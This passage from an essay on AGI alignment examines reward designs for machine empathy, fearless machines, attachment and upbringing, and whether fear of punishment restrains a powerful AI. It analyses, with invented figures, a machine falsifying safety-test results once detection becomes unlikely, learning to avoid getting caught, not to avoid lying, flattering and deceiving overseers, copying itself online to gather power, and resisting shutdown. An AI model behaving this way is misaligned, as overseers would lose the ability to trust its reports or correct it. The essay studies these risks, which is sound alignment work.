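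Even the complete circuit would need something to balance it. Sympathy Reward responds to how people seem to feel, and wanting someone to feel pleasure isn't quite the same as wanting what is good for her. Byrnes expects a powerful machine driven by Sympathy Reward alone to maximise bliss, for example by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. He thinks Approval Reward usually stops people from doing this sort of thing. Adding fear would not obviously help, since a machine could fear for itself and still impose bliss on everyone else.

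The effect of removing all negative reward depends on how the designer does it. If the task has a fixed length, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the machine's choices unchanged, as in the earlier example of injury and idleness. Cutting negative rewards to zero can change those choices.

If the technician example runs for four steps and now counts her distress during the rescue, leaving her in the lift scores −8 at each step, or −32 in total. Freeing her scores −11 in the first step (−8 for her distress and −3 for the effort) and 0 in the other three, or −11 in total. Adding 11 to the reward at every step raises these totals to 12 and 33. No reward is negative now, and freeing her is still better by 21. If the designer instead sets every negative reward to zero, both plans score 0. The machine then has no preference between them, and if filling in a form scored even 0.1, it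 would do that instead of freeing her.

If the task instead ended as soon as the technician got out, freeing her would score 0 after the shift, because the single step of −11 becomes 0. Leaving her in the lift would score 12, so the machine would keep her there to go on collecting rewards.

The designer must also add the constant to the final reward, not to P. Adding a constant c to P adds F × A × c to the reward. This term grows with arousal, so the machine could raise its reward just by seeking out people it found exciting.

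Cutting negative rewards to zero from the start of training would also prevent the machine from learning to detect displeasure in others by Byrnes's method, because it would never experience displeasure itself. Restoring the negative half of Sympathy Reward later would not be enough, because the circuit would have no displeasure signal as input.

### Reading fear without feeling it

Byrnes suggests several ways to keep the simulation working while leaving out an emotion such as spite, and they would apply equally to fear. One is to set the emotion very low. The predictor would then have some examples to learn from, and the machine's own fear might be too faint to affect its plans. Nobody knows how faint the fear could be before the predictor stopped learning.

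Another option, which S.M.'s history suggests, is to include fear only during training. But a brain-like AGI never stops learning, so its concepts would keep changing. A predictor that learned what fear was like in the first year might no longer respond to the right concepts in the tenth, and the AGI would have no new fear of its own to correct the predictor.

In the third option, the machine would learn about fear from watching a lot of video of people, not from its own feelings. To predict what people did next, it would have to form some concept of being afraid. Programmers would then search inside the trained system for that concept (a method called interpretability), label it, and connect it to the displeasure signal by hand. Byrnes currently leans towards this approach. He is less hopeful about designing the emotion concepts by hand from the start, because fear is recognisable mostly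 through its connections to everything else in the world, and the machine has to learn those.

All of these approaches would be easier with a detailed account of how human emotions work, and Byrnes says nobody has one. The labels also create a dilemma. If the programmers keep correcting the machine with new examples of frightened and calm people, the examples will eventually be wrong in some new situation, such as when a new drug makes terrified patients look relaxed, and the machine will learn the mistake. If they stop, the machine's concepts will keep changing until the old labels no longer mean what they did. Byrnes dislikes both options but mostly prefers to keep updating, partly because people's own reactions also keep changing as they learn.

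An AGI with human-like fear could also misread fear in others, as people do, but the problem would be milder because it could learn from its own fear response. If it relied on hand-labelled concepts instead, its compassion would depend on how well the programmers labelled them.

### Machines with something to lose

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) think it is a mistake to build a machine that has nothing to fear for. They argue that most work on artificial empathy encourages sociopathic behaviour because it teaches machines to recognise emotions or act sympathetically without feeling anything. They conclude that a safe AI must be "artificially vulnerable" as well as fully empathic.

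Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed a way to make a machine vulnerable. Crable explains in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that the machine would treat certain internal variables as its "integrity" or "health" and try to keep them in balance. Damasio told her that an empathic AI must behave as if harm to others were happening to itself. Crable points out that human sociopaths at least fear the consequences for themselves, whereas today's AI has no such restraint. She also warns that threatening a machine with shutdown could teach it to avoid detection.

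Naoto Yoshida and Man have since tested part of the idea in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024). Their simulated agents learn by reinforcement to keep their energy near a set level, as an animal regulates its body temperature. Each agent's "drive" D measures how far its energy is from that level, and its reward is proportional to the fall in D from one step to the next.

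The simplest simulation imitates a study in which capuchin monkeys passed food through a mesh. One agent has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner, who can do nothing. Each agent's energy is high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping at each step. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the agent with the food. One pursued only its own balance. One could also observe its partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy. In a third, which they call affective empathy, the partner's drive counted towards its own:

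D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner)

Agents in the last version had both kinds of empathy. Only agents with the coupled drive learned to share. Those that could only see their partner's energy let the partner starve, even though this ended the run for both. Agents with only the coupled drive passed food constantly because they couldn't tell when it was needed, while those that could also see their partner's energy passed it mainly when that energy was low.

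The equations show why. The drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. Suppose the agent's own energy is high and its partner's is low. Looking one step ahead, passing food reduces the coupled drive by half of 2.95, or about 1.5, while the risk of going hungry by not eating adds only a tenth of 2.95, or about 0.3. Without coupling, passing food does not reduce the agent's drive, but the risk of going hungry remains. The experiment illustrates that knowing about a need does not create a motive to meet it, but the definition of the reward made this result almost certain.

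The same pattern appeared when the agent had to carry food along a row of five positions and when two agents moved freely around a field. In the field, an agent that ran too low on energy or had a random accident could not move until its partner fed it. Agents with coupled drives learned to fetch food and revive each other.

None of these agents had anything like fear in much detail. They had no innate reactions to danger, no anxious state and no arousal signal, though their reward could be negative when the drive rose. They needed vulnerability in order to help only in a weak sense, if at all. Yoshida and Man define a vulnerable agent as one that finds it harder to look after itself as its condition worsens. Agents in the field fit this definition because they could not move when weak, but agents in the food-passing task did not, because hunger did not affect what they could do. Agents shared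 in both tasks, so the coupling seems to have mattered more than the vulnerability.

Having needs may still help an agent understand the needs of others. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) removed the agents' direct access to each other's energy. Each agent instead displayed an "emotional expression", five numbers that a fixed formula produced from its energy. The agent with the food trained a decoder to work out its energy from its own expression, then applied it to its partner's expression. This is close to Byrnes's empathetic simulation, in which predictors trained on one's own feelings predict someone else's.

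On the row of positions, pairs in which the agent had both kinds of empathy and a trained decoder survived for about 2,600 to 2,800 steps on average. With an untrained decoder, they survived for only about 1,100 to 1,200. When the agent perceived its partner's state but did not share the partner's drive, the pair survived for fewer than 400 steps, whether or not the decoder was trained. An agent with no energy needs would have had nothing to train the decoder on, which supports Byrnes's worry about missing emotions. But both agents produced their expressions with the same formula, whereas a machine's body would not express fear as a human face does, so a decoder trained only on the machine would probably misread people.

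Yoshida and Man did not test an agent that had no needs and cared only about its partner, though that comparison would be the most useful for judging whether empathy requires vulnerability. The formula suggests that such an agent would share even more readily if it could read its partner's state in some other way, such as through labelled emotion concepts, because it would have no competing needs of its own.

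Vulnerability also brings back the problem that removing fear was meant to solve. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that a machine with a sense of its own vulnerability should act to minimise threats to its existence. Those threats would include people who might switch it off. *Artificial consciousness*, a review of work on conscious machines, notes that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on such research until 2050 because the machines might suffer.

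Coupling would not necessarily put people first, either. In the food-passing task, when both agents are hungry, eating lowers the coupled drive by about 2.9 and sharing by about 1.5, so the agent feeds itself before its partner. That does little harm when the next meal is one step away, but a powerful machine built on the same formula could put its own survival ahead of a person's when only one could be saved.

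## What attachment would have to supply in a fearless machine

Yoshida and Man's agents shared food because the programmers had written the partner's hunger into the reward. Kochanska's fearless children developed a conscience less directly, through a close relationship with a parent. Treating a machine kindly would supply only what the parent brings to such a relationship, and the designer would have to build in most of what the child brings.

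### What the child brings

A toddler with little fear still likes being held, sung to and chased. An actor-critic system does not take pleasure in company by default. If its reward function contains no term for company, the machine will value its trainers only for the other rewards they bring.

*Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory, Mental Imagery* (2022) proposes building in the pleasure by reverse-engineering how mammals bond, starting with the oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward circuit. The resulting machine would have the temperament of a cheerful dog that seeks people out and forms lasting attachments. This affiliative reward would not be enough to make the machine care about people, because a reward for contact is the same whether or not the contact does the other person any good. The machine might keep a lonely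 man talking until three in the morning because it enjoyed his company. To mind that he was exhausted, it would also need something like Sympathy Reward.

The children who did well in Kochanska's studies also cooperated willingly. A programmer could get obedience from a machine by rewarding each completed instruction, but a child who wants to please his mother also picks up wishes she has never stated. To do the same, a machine would probably need something like Approval Reward in its code.

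Dependence is the one thing nobody would have to build into the machine, because at first it would need people for electricity and repairs. In *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, the AI researcher David Jilk argues that until robots can run the power stations and maintain one another, an AGI will have a practical interest in keeping humanity alive. But a tenant can depend on his landlord without becoming fond of him. A baby's dependence matters for attachment because the same person feeds and comforts him thousands of times, and he enjoys it. A machine that took no pleasure in comfort would learn only that its power supply was important, and it would lose its reason to cooperate once it could run the power stations itself.

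Children also grow up slowly. For well over a decade, a boy is weaker than the adults around him, and he spends much of that time with other children, who stop playing with him if he cheats. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI might run a thousand times faster than a brain, and so could get 20 years of experience in about a week. If its upbringing required 5,000 hours of live conversation with people, they would take seven months even without a break, and a rival team that skipped them would finish far sooner. Several copies of the machine could talk to different people at once and then merge what they had learned, though Byrnes suspects this would teach somewhat less than the same conversations in sequence.

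He would prefer the machine to learn mainly by watching people on video, which programmers can speed up. But video may not be enough for the kind of mutually responsive relationship Kochanska studied, which requires someone who responds. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* concedes that watching video could lead to Sympathy Reward but not to Approval Reward, since nobody on the screen is thinking about the machine. Live interaction with people is the slowest part of the upbringing, but it is also the part that most resembles what helped the fearless children.

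### Raising a machine in a family

In *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, Jilk, Herd and colleagues (2017) proposed giving a machine both social drives and an upbringing. They considered machines built by reverse-engineering the essential computations of the human brain, and argued that comparisons with people, often a mistake when thinking about AI, are appropriate for such machines. Hardwired drives for caregiving, affiliation and cooperation would operate before the machine had any concepts or language. The machine would also have plenty of good human company and moral examples.

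The drives were also meant to be satiable, as hunger is, so that the machine would not pursue any one reward to extremes. This suits a drive for company, because a machine that had talked to enough people would turn to something else. It suits concern for others less well, because if helping ten people satisfied the machine, it would have no motive to help an eleventh.

Jilk and colleagues suggest that drives promoting social interaction may be essential for developing a human-like mind, whereas Byrnes thinks a machine could be highly capable without them. If Jilk and colleagues are right, even a careless company would have a reason to include some sociability. But it might not include enough to make the machine care about others, since sociable people can still exploit them.

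In his later essay, Jilk recommends raising an AGI much like a human child, in a caring and supportive environment. He argues that people know far more about how children develop morally than about how an alien kind of mind would, and that a machine raised this way would be more likely to see itself as continuous with humanity. He doesn't claim to know what it would want as an adult, just as parents don't know this about their children. One reader objected that small errors could ruin the plan, because a mind very close to a human one might still be paranoid. Another asked why the machine would respond to its upbringing as a well-behaved child does.

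Byrnes argues that kind treatment wouldn't make the machine care about others unless it had the right innate drives. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth with all the affection they would give a child, and some of these people have lost limbs. A dog raised in the same home usually turns out well because it inherited different drives. Byrnes also borrows an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI safety. Children respond to kind parents by becoming kind because evolution gave them that response. A programmer would have to write the same response into the machine, and anyone who knew how to do that could more easily make the machine kind however it was treated.

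The last step is less certain than the rest, because even a machine whose kindness depends on nothing in its environment has to learn what people are and what is good for them. Byrnes thinks that prosocial goals come from suitable instincts and suitable experience, and he mentions the Romanian orphanages as evidence of what happens to children who have only the instincts. He finds the 2017 paper generally reasonable because Jilk and colleagues meant to install human social instincts before putting the machine in a family. He guesses that a loving family would probably work as an upbringing for a machine with those instincts, though it may be neither necessary nor practical.

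The effects of even a successful childhood might not last. A brain-like AGI would keep learning after it left its trainers, and Byrnes compares it to a young adult who moves to a distant city and finds that other habits and beliefs suit him better than his parents'. As a first approximation, he advises designers to forget about childhood and ask what the reward function will favour after years in the real world. But he adds that an AGI might do something irreversible while still young, or rewrite its own code in a way that made its early desires permanent. Kochanska's studies can't show how long the effects of an upbringing last, since they follow children who mostly still live with their parents.

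In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, Seth Herd (2025) still accepts much of the logic of the paper he wrote with Jilk but not its optimistic conclusions, which he says he only half endorsed at the time, as a compromise with his co-authors. In a reply to a reader, he gives two reasons. Human social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer, so an AGI probably won't have them. People who do have them are also not reliably good outside the society that keeps them in check, and society would not keep an AGI in check. The first reason might no longer apply if research like Byrnes's succeeds, but the second would apply even to a perfect copy of a person.

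### Whether love needs a mechanism of its own

Byrnes sees no use for love, play or loneliness drives in making an AGI safe, though the attachment view might seem to require love in addition to his Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. He thinks love, play and loneliness probably do have separate circuits in the human hypothalamus, but that the engineering principles behind companionate love are "not interestingly different" from those behind his two social rewards. In other words, an engineer who could build those two rewards would learn nothing new by building love.

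Byrnes may be right about the principles and still be leaving out enjoyment of another person's company. In Kochanska's data, a child's enjoyment of his mother's company accounted for part of the link between her responsiveness and his good behavior. A child can enjoy a game of peekaboo without being pleased that his mother is happy or that she thinks well of him. Byrnes recommends a reward for paying attention to people, which partly provides for this enjoyment, so his design contains some of what others would call love.

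Loneliness raises a harder problem for a designer who wants to remove fear. An infant who protests when his mother leaves is distressed even though nothing is threatening him. Removing only threat responses would leave this distress in place, but removing anything that resembles anxiety would probably eliminate it. The machine might then enjoy its friends' company but seldom think of them when they were away.

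### Hinton's maternal instincts

The best-known proposal for making machines care gives the AI the role of the mother rather than the child. In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, suggested giving AI "maternal instincts", as Rogelberg (2025) reported in the Fortune article *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. Hinton expects AI to become much more intelligent than people, and according to the article, the only example he can cite of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

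Hinton has since repeated the idea. He told an audience in Toronto that AIs must care more about us than about themselves and should want people to realise their "full but rather limited potential". He added that only AIs like that would protect us from rogue ones. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* quotes him calling the proposal "the best I can do here, so far". He has not provided a method, and in October 2026 IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* noted that nobody else had a reliable one either.

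Hinton has responded to the worry that a machine would edit away its own instincts. SaskToday quotes him as saying that most such AI mothers would not want to lose the maternal instinct, because they would not want us to die. This is plausible for changes the machine makes deliberately, since few parents would take a pill that made them indifferent to their children. But it applies much less to gradual changes from continual learning, which could happen without the machine deciding to change.

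Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the proposal a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI", in which a system can act only to complete the objectives people give it, within fixed guardrails. According to The Decoder, the guardrails would include empathy and subservience to humans, along with simple rules such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. He regards these guardrails as the machine's equivalent of instincts. But subservience is an odd comparison to motherhood, because a mother attends to her baby's needs even when that means refusing him something he wants, such as a knife.

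That is roughly why others dislike the idea. TechCentral.ie reports that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li publicly disagreed with Hinton and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Babies have very little agency, and an AGI that saw competent adults as babies might look after them well without letting them decide anything.

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. He thinks a machine could at best simulate caring, which would not guarantee how it behaved when its incentives changed. This is a good objection to training a chatbot to sound motherly, but it is weaker against a brain-like AGI, where the caring would be part of the incentives. Such a machine would not need oxytocin if another signal had the same effect on what it learned to want.

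Hinton describes a carer's bond with a child, whereas Kochanska studied a child's bond with his mother. A child who loves his mother learns to want what she wants, at a time when she is stronger and knows more than he does. A mother's concern for her baby doesn't depend on his knowing anything or doing anything for her in return. Kochanska's results therefore don't directly support giving a machine maternal instincts, and such a machine could fail even if all her findings are true. The most relevant human evidence is the argument by Decety and colleagues that concern for strangers grew out of parental care, but this is a theory about evolution and doesn't show that a parent could care without fear.

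A parent's fear can also protect a child in situations where compassion cannot easily do so. A toddler laughing at the edge of a pond is not in distress, so Byrnes's compassion circuit would register only that he is happy. His mother runs to him because she is frightened on his behalf. A machine without fear would have to rely on prediction, with its critic assigning a low value to any future in which the boy drowns. That should be possible if the machine has learned that toddlers can drown in ponds and can still predict its own displeasure at that outcome. If its designers had also removed the anticipation of bad outcomes, it would not react until he fell in.

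*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) tries to join the two bonds by arguing that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. Children at first unconditionally accept what they learn about care, then refine it through experience, and may eventually know more than the person who taught them. The paper also makes Hinton's demand more exact by requiring that no increase in the value of the machine's own goals ever make it worthwhile to cross the boundary that care sets.

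This is a stronger requirement than giving people a large weight in the reward function. Suppose a machine ranks its options by

value = G + wH

where G is the gain to its own goals, H is the change in a person's welfare and w is how much it cares. Hinton's phrase "more about us" would mean setting w above 1. If w is 10, the machine will not do 1 unit of harm for a gain of 9, but it will for a gain of 11, and a more capable machine will find larger gains. No finite weight prevents this. A strict boundary does, but it cannot forbid every risk to people, since even driving to the shops carries a small one. Somebody still has to decide which risks count as crossing it.

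### One safeguard instead of two

The STAR model implies that fear and affection can each partly make up for a lack of the other. If so, an ordinary child can learn to treat people decently through either one, while a machine built without fear would have to rely on affection.

The equation given earlier for the model shows how much this could matter. Removing fear fixes fearlessness at some high value, T\*, which leaves

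C = (a + b₁T\*) + (b₂ + b₃T\*)A

Each unit of missing affection adds b₂ + b₃T\* to callousness. With invented values of 0.3 for b₂ and 0.1 for b₃, a unit adds 0.3 in a child of average fearfulness and 0.8 in a machine five units more fearless. The same flaw in the affiliative drive would therefore raise callousness nearly three times as much in the machine. Researchers estimated this relationship in preschool children, and nobody knows whether it stays linear that far outside the children's range of fearlessness.

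A rough calculation also suggests that a machine without fear would be less reliable. If attachment and fear each fail as safeguards in one design out of ten, and the failures are unrelated, both fail in one design out of a hundred. With attachment alone, one design out of ten has no working safeguard. In practice the failures would be related, because the same programmers would write both drives with the same misunderstandings, so fear would add less protection than this calculation suggests. Fear could also fail by teaching the machine only to avoid punishment. And a designer can add protections that no child has, such as a direct penalty for deception.

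Evolution has not made affiliation reliable either. Herd estimates that 5 to 10% of people have weak or absent prosocial mechanisms. That estimate is high, but even a much lower rate would be alarming in a machine that people intended to copy millions of times.

### Whom the machine would bond with

An affiliative drive that worked perfectly could still attach the machine to the wrong things. Byrnes describes two opposite errors. The machine might be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or it might care so much about teddy bears that it gave them resources that people needed. A talking doll could set off the innate detectors in his scheme, while a paralysed man who communicates by blinking might not.

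Learning can correct such errors or introduce new ones. Someone who thinks of bees as little automatons may start to care about them after reading an essay, or because his friends do. Byrnes thinks people sometimes shut others out because it feels better to, and better detectors would not stop a machine from doing the same. He would tune an AGI to care about people specifically, and rely on people's wish to see animals treated well. He admits that people mostly have this wish when it requires no sacrifice from them, so animals would be least protected where protecting them required a large sacrifice.

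A programmer would have more control over whose opinion mattered to the machine than parents have over whom their teenager admires. Byrnes suggests that software for recognising people in video could pick out those whose approval the machine should want. Whoever ran the project would choose these people, and anyone able to imitate a chosen person's face and voice might be able to exploit the machine's attachment to them.

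Wanting approval could also teach the machine to deceive. Byrnes imagines a machine that wants the approval of a man called Hugh. Hugh will sometimes approve because the machine was honest and sometimes because it only seemed so, so these occasions have his approval in common but not honesty. Seeming honest is also easier to learn, because it predicts Hugh's immediate reaction. Byrnes therefore expects such a machine to flatter and deceive. Kochanska's fearless toddlers learned from the same kind of motive, but their mothers could usually tell when they were lying.

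He would rather start from something the machine innately likes. A machine that hated being confused and enjoyed understanding things might come to admire people who share those tastes, and then take pride in being clear and truthful itself. He believes his own scruples about honesty arose this way, though he admits he is hazy about the mechanism. Hatred of confusion is an aversive signal, so a designer who excluded all aversive signals along with fear could not use this method as he describes it.

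Finally, attachment to some people can be a reason to harm others. In Herd's account of historical atrocities, some of the instigators are psychopaths, and many other participants talk themselves into false beliefs about the victims. But ordinary people without those beliefs sometimes take part too, because they think their families will suffer if they refuse. A machine devoted to the few hundred people who raised it could likewise decide to harm others to protect them. Even if it treated every human as a friend, it would still have to choose when its friends' interests conflicted, and it would tend to favor the people it knew best.

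## Whether fear of being caught could restrain a powerful machine

An attachment drive could go wrong in many ways, so a designer might put fear back as a second safeguard. Suppose the conditioning theory is entirely right about people, and a man returns a lost wallet only because past punishment has made him anxious about keeping it. The same anxiety might not make a powerful machine trustworthy, because the machine, unlike the man, might not live among others who are about as strong and clever as it is.

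### A penalty that shrinks with power

Suppose an AGI can gain 10 units of reward by falsifying the results of a safety test, and would lose 1,000 if its operators found out and punished it. Let d be the chance that they notice, and s the chance that they can still impose the penalty once they have noticed. Falsifying the results is then worth

10 − 1,000 × d × s

An AGI that fears only the penalty will stay honest as long as d × s, the chance of being caught times the chance of then being punished, is above 1%. But both chances fall as the AGI becomes more capable. A better forger leaves fewer traces, and a machine with copies of itself on other people's computers is hard to punish even when everybody knows what it did. The figures below are invented.

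| The machine | Chance people notice | Chance they can still punish | Expected penalty | Net value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 20% | 100% | 200 | −190 |
| Skilled | 2% | 100% | 20 | −10 |
| Skilled, with copies elsewhere | 2% | 40% | 8 | +2 |
| Far more able than its operators | 0.1% | 10% | 0.1 | +9.9 |

In the first two rows the machine behaves perfectly, and its operators cannot tell from its conduct that the good behaviour will end. They could raise the penalty, but in the last row it would have to exceed 100,000 to deter even this small fraud. A more capable machine can also gain more by cheating. A larger penalty also gives the machine a stronger motive to disable the people who could impose it.

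The machine doesn't have to make this calculation, because its critic can learn the same lesson from experience. If operators penalise only the lies they detect, the penalty follows detection more reliably than lying. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes expects such a learner to turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he imagines an AGI in a laboratory that breaks a rule in some small, deniable way. Nobody notices, and it gets what it wanted. After enough of these successes, it learns that breaking rules in secret generally works, and eventually it copies itself onto the internet and starts gathering power.

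Byrnes compares this AGI with himself. He imagines that Omega, an all-powerful being, offers him a new secret bargain every day. On the first day, pressing a button would save 100,000 people from ever catching HIV, but would also put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away ever to affect him. He would press it. By the tenth day, the button would get his spouse a small bubble tea, but would also destroy a planet with billions of happy aliens. He would refuse, even though nobody could ever find out. He would know that the aliens had suffered, and thinking about it would be as unpleasant as stubbing his toe.

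In the formula, d is always 1 for Byrnes because he knows what he has done. Gaining power would not lower d, though he could still try not to think about the aliens. A reward function that depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world, which Byrnes calls "behaviorist", cannot produce this kind of penalty. One that also depends on the machine's thoughts could, but he doesn't think that is enough to make the machine safe. A curiosity drive, for example, also depends on thoughts, and he thinks it makes an AGI more dangerous.

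### Fear that outlasts the threat

A defender of the conditioning theory could reply that learned avoidance doesn't depend so closely on the odds of being caught. A boy who has learned to leave the biscuit tin alone doesn't check whether his father is at home. Because he never takes a biscuit, he never finds out that his father stopped minding years ago. Similarly, if early penalties gave lying a very low value, an AGI would not lie, so it would never experience lying safely.

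A machine that feared being caught might stay afraid even after being told that the danger had passed. Byrnes distinguishes learning about the world from learning what to want, and the first can happen without the second. Someone may know that a house spider is harmless and still be unable to pick it up. An AGI could likewise know that its operators were powerless and still recoil from deceiving them.

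But learned fear does fade if the cue keeps appearing without the punishment, a process psychologists call extinction. Even the puppies that Solomon's group punished at once held out for only about two weeks before they ate the forbidden meat. Suppose an AGI starts out valuing a lie at −10, and each unpunished lie moves that value a tenth of the way towards zero. After n such lies the value is

−10 × 0.9ⁿ

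After 16 such lies, the aversion to lying is about −1.9, so a lie that gains the machine 2 units is worthwhile. The defender's reply depends on the machine never telling the first lie, but a gain of more than 10 would be enough to make it do so. The machine might also say something false by mistake and find that nobody objected, or begin with flattery and convenient omissions, which are similar enough to lying to weaken the aversion. A machine that talked to thousands of people at once could tell 16 lies in seconds.

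An AGI might try to protect its own aversions. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and he calls this kind of avoidance "deliberate incomplete exploration". A machine that valued honesty could refuse to practise lying for the same reason, but one that feared only punishment would have much less reason to refuse. Once nobody could punish it, its aversion to lying would make it miss opportunities without protecting it from anything. People with phobias often pay a therapist to help get rid of them, and a machine that can edit its own code might remove its aversion itself.

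The designer could instead stop the aversion from updating. But Byrnes's dilemma about emotion labels applies to every learned gut reaction, and a frozen aversion would gradually stop fitting the world. A machine that learned early to recoil from false sentences might later communicate mostly through charts and simulations, and feel no aversion to misleading people with those. Byrnes mostly prefers to keep updating, but then the fear is subject to extinction.

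Pausing some updates can still be useful. In Byrnes's account of compassion, the brain's learned detector for other people updates only when a person is present. People therefore don't unlearn compassion by thinking about those who are far away, and Byrnes can care about aliens he will never meet. He used to draw a general connection between pausing updates and not being ruthless, but in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he says this was a mistake. Pausing alone produces phobias and risk aversion. His reward protects the aliens because it depends on whether he believes they are happy.

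### A pessimist and an optimist on honesty

Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether human decency depends on a slim chance of getting caught. The *Notes* present his doubts as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist on his shoulders.

The pessimist begins with the desire for admiration, which some writers think explains much of human behaviour. A machine that wanted people to admire it could brainwash them, then alter their brains so that they could feel more adulation than any human ever has. The pessimist's next example is Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. The thought occurs to him because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligence could devise lies for which the idea of getting caught made no sense, so nothing would hold it back. On this view, Approval Reward produces cooperation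 only among people powerful enough to catch and shame one another.

The optimist answers that Approval Reward also produces pride, which need not be a plan to win anyone's approval. People sometimes care how they would look to a favourite cartoon character, and they don't plan to brainwash the character into liking them. Byrnes shows how pride could develop using the example of Bob, whose friends admire wine experts. Bob finds it rewarding when his talk about wine pleases them. Later he enjoys imagining their reaction when they aren't there, and eventually he takes pride in being a wine expert. If his friends had admired honesty instead, he might have acquired a reason to be honest when alone.

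The pessimist doubts that pride can last without occasional real approval and disapproval to renew it. People's behavior deteriorates when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held a great deal of power for 30 years and, the optimist thinks, stayed fairly sane and humble. One leader is weak evidence, especially since the optimist admits his power was not absolute. The optimist also suggests that if people need occasional reminders, engineers might find the setting responsible and change it in a machine. The pessimist suspects that the need comes from the updating dilemma and can't be removed by changing a setting.

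The optimist has a better argument, based on what Byrnes fears. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with someone in public when he is confident that he is right, even though he knows the person will be annoyed and think less of him. If he simply feared disapproval, the disagreement should worry him more than the lie. The optimist concludes that Byrnes takes pride in being honest and correct, and dreads failing at that even in private.

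One reader of the *Notes* suggested a reply for the pessimist. Confidence in being right may include expecting others to agree eventually, and if so, Byrnes is still counting on their future approval. This is hard to settle by introspection, and Byrnes is only one person.

Byrnes's distinction between risk aversion and niceness doesn't depend on the introspection. A nice person doesn't want to hurt you, while a merely risk-averse person doesn't want to try to hurt you and fail. Byrnes expects a ruthless AGI that feared getting caught to wait until it had a really good plan. He concludes that a motive such as pride in one's honesty can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in certain setups, such as one where the pride grows from an innate love of understanding things.

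Kochanska's research gives this view limited support. Fearless children who had a good relationship with their mother were more likely to follow rules when nobody was watching. But the adults were gone for only a few minutes, and the children had no power over them when they returned. No human study can show whether pride would still restrain an agent that nobody could ever correct.

### Why sympathy also needs restraint

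Byrnes thinks even a machine with strong sympathy would need restraint, because of the kind of goal that Sympathy Reward creates. It makes a machine want people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure, and a capable planner looks for the most effective way to bring that about. If a woman would rather struggle with a novel than lie drugged and contented on a table, the planner would have reason to drug her anyway. It would take her refusal into account only if it affected how she was going to feel. It would also have a reason to gain power, as it would with almost any goal about the future. In the extreme case, it might replace humanity with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

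Byrnes relies on Approval Reward for restraint because it leads people to respect one another's preferences. He thinks it should be possible to balance it with Sympathy Reward, which would override everything else if it were extremely strong and do nothing if it were extremely weak. Somewhere in between, Sympathy Reward should have some influence without taking over, but nobody knows where that range lies or how wide it is.

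The pessimist worries that the desire for bliss would still win in the end. A machine that wanted bliss but also followed social norms might gradually change the norms, without ever deciding to, until they allowed what it wanted. The optimist replies that an intelligent machine would notice this pattern in its own behaviour and disapprove of it. The optimist also argues that human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, while a single dominant AI could look ahead.

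The pessimist then accuses the optimist of inconsistency, for saying that pride is safe because it makes an agent ignore consequences and then relying on it to make the agent foresee them. The optimist answers that a person can care both about acting decently now and about being a force for good over a lifetime. Many people do care about both, but that doesn't show which concern would prevail when they conflicted. Byrnes ends up thinking that the problem is a real danger but can be solved in principle.

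Fear of punishment would be a poor substitute for pride here. A machine that wanted to drug everyone but feared being stopped would wait until nobody could stop it. People would be permanently safe only if the machine objected to drugging them against their will.

### Whether shame is a kind of fear

If Approval Reward is to restrain a machine, a designer who removes fear has to avoid removing shame as well. Pride develops from the pleasant half of Approval Reward and shame from the unpleasant half. Neither requires danger to oneself, so deleting the innate reactions to predators and heights would leave both in place.

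Byrnes's mental picture of getting caught is harder to separate from fear, because an unpleasant state that comes with the thought of doing something shameful is nearly the definition of anticipatory anxiety. Without such states, a machine might feel ashamed only after it had lied, much as the puppies punished late ate the meat first and were upset afterwards. The machine could still hold back without feeling anxious if its critic predicted shame and assigned a low value to plans that led to it. If the designer removed that prediction too, shame would come too late to prevent the first lie.

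A designer who banned all aversive signals would remove shame and leave only pride. Suppose a machine has made a mistake in a report. Admitting it brings 2 units of reward from pride. Hiding it brings 3 units because the project finishes on time, but shame subtracts 5, for a total of −2, so the machine admits the mistake. Without shame, hiding the mistake is worth 3, so the machine hides it. Doubling the reward from pride to 4 would make the machine admit the mistake again. Pride can therefore replace shame in principle, but the designer would have to make it strong enough to outweigh whatever the machine could gain by lying, and those gains grow with the machine's power.

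People may differ in how much they rely on shame. Byrnes says he is more neurotic than most, so other honest people may not picture getting caught as he does. S.M., who rated her shame and guilt as low as she could, has no criminal convictions. But she may have felt shame as a child, so her case can't show whether pride would develop properly in someone who had never felt shame.

### Paying a cautious machine

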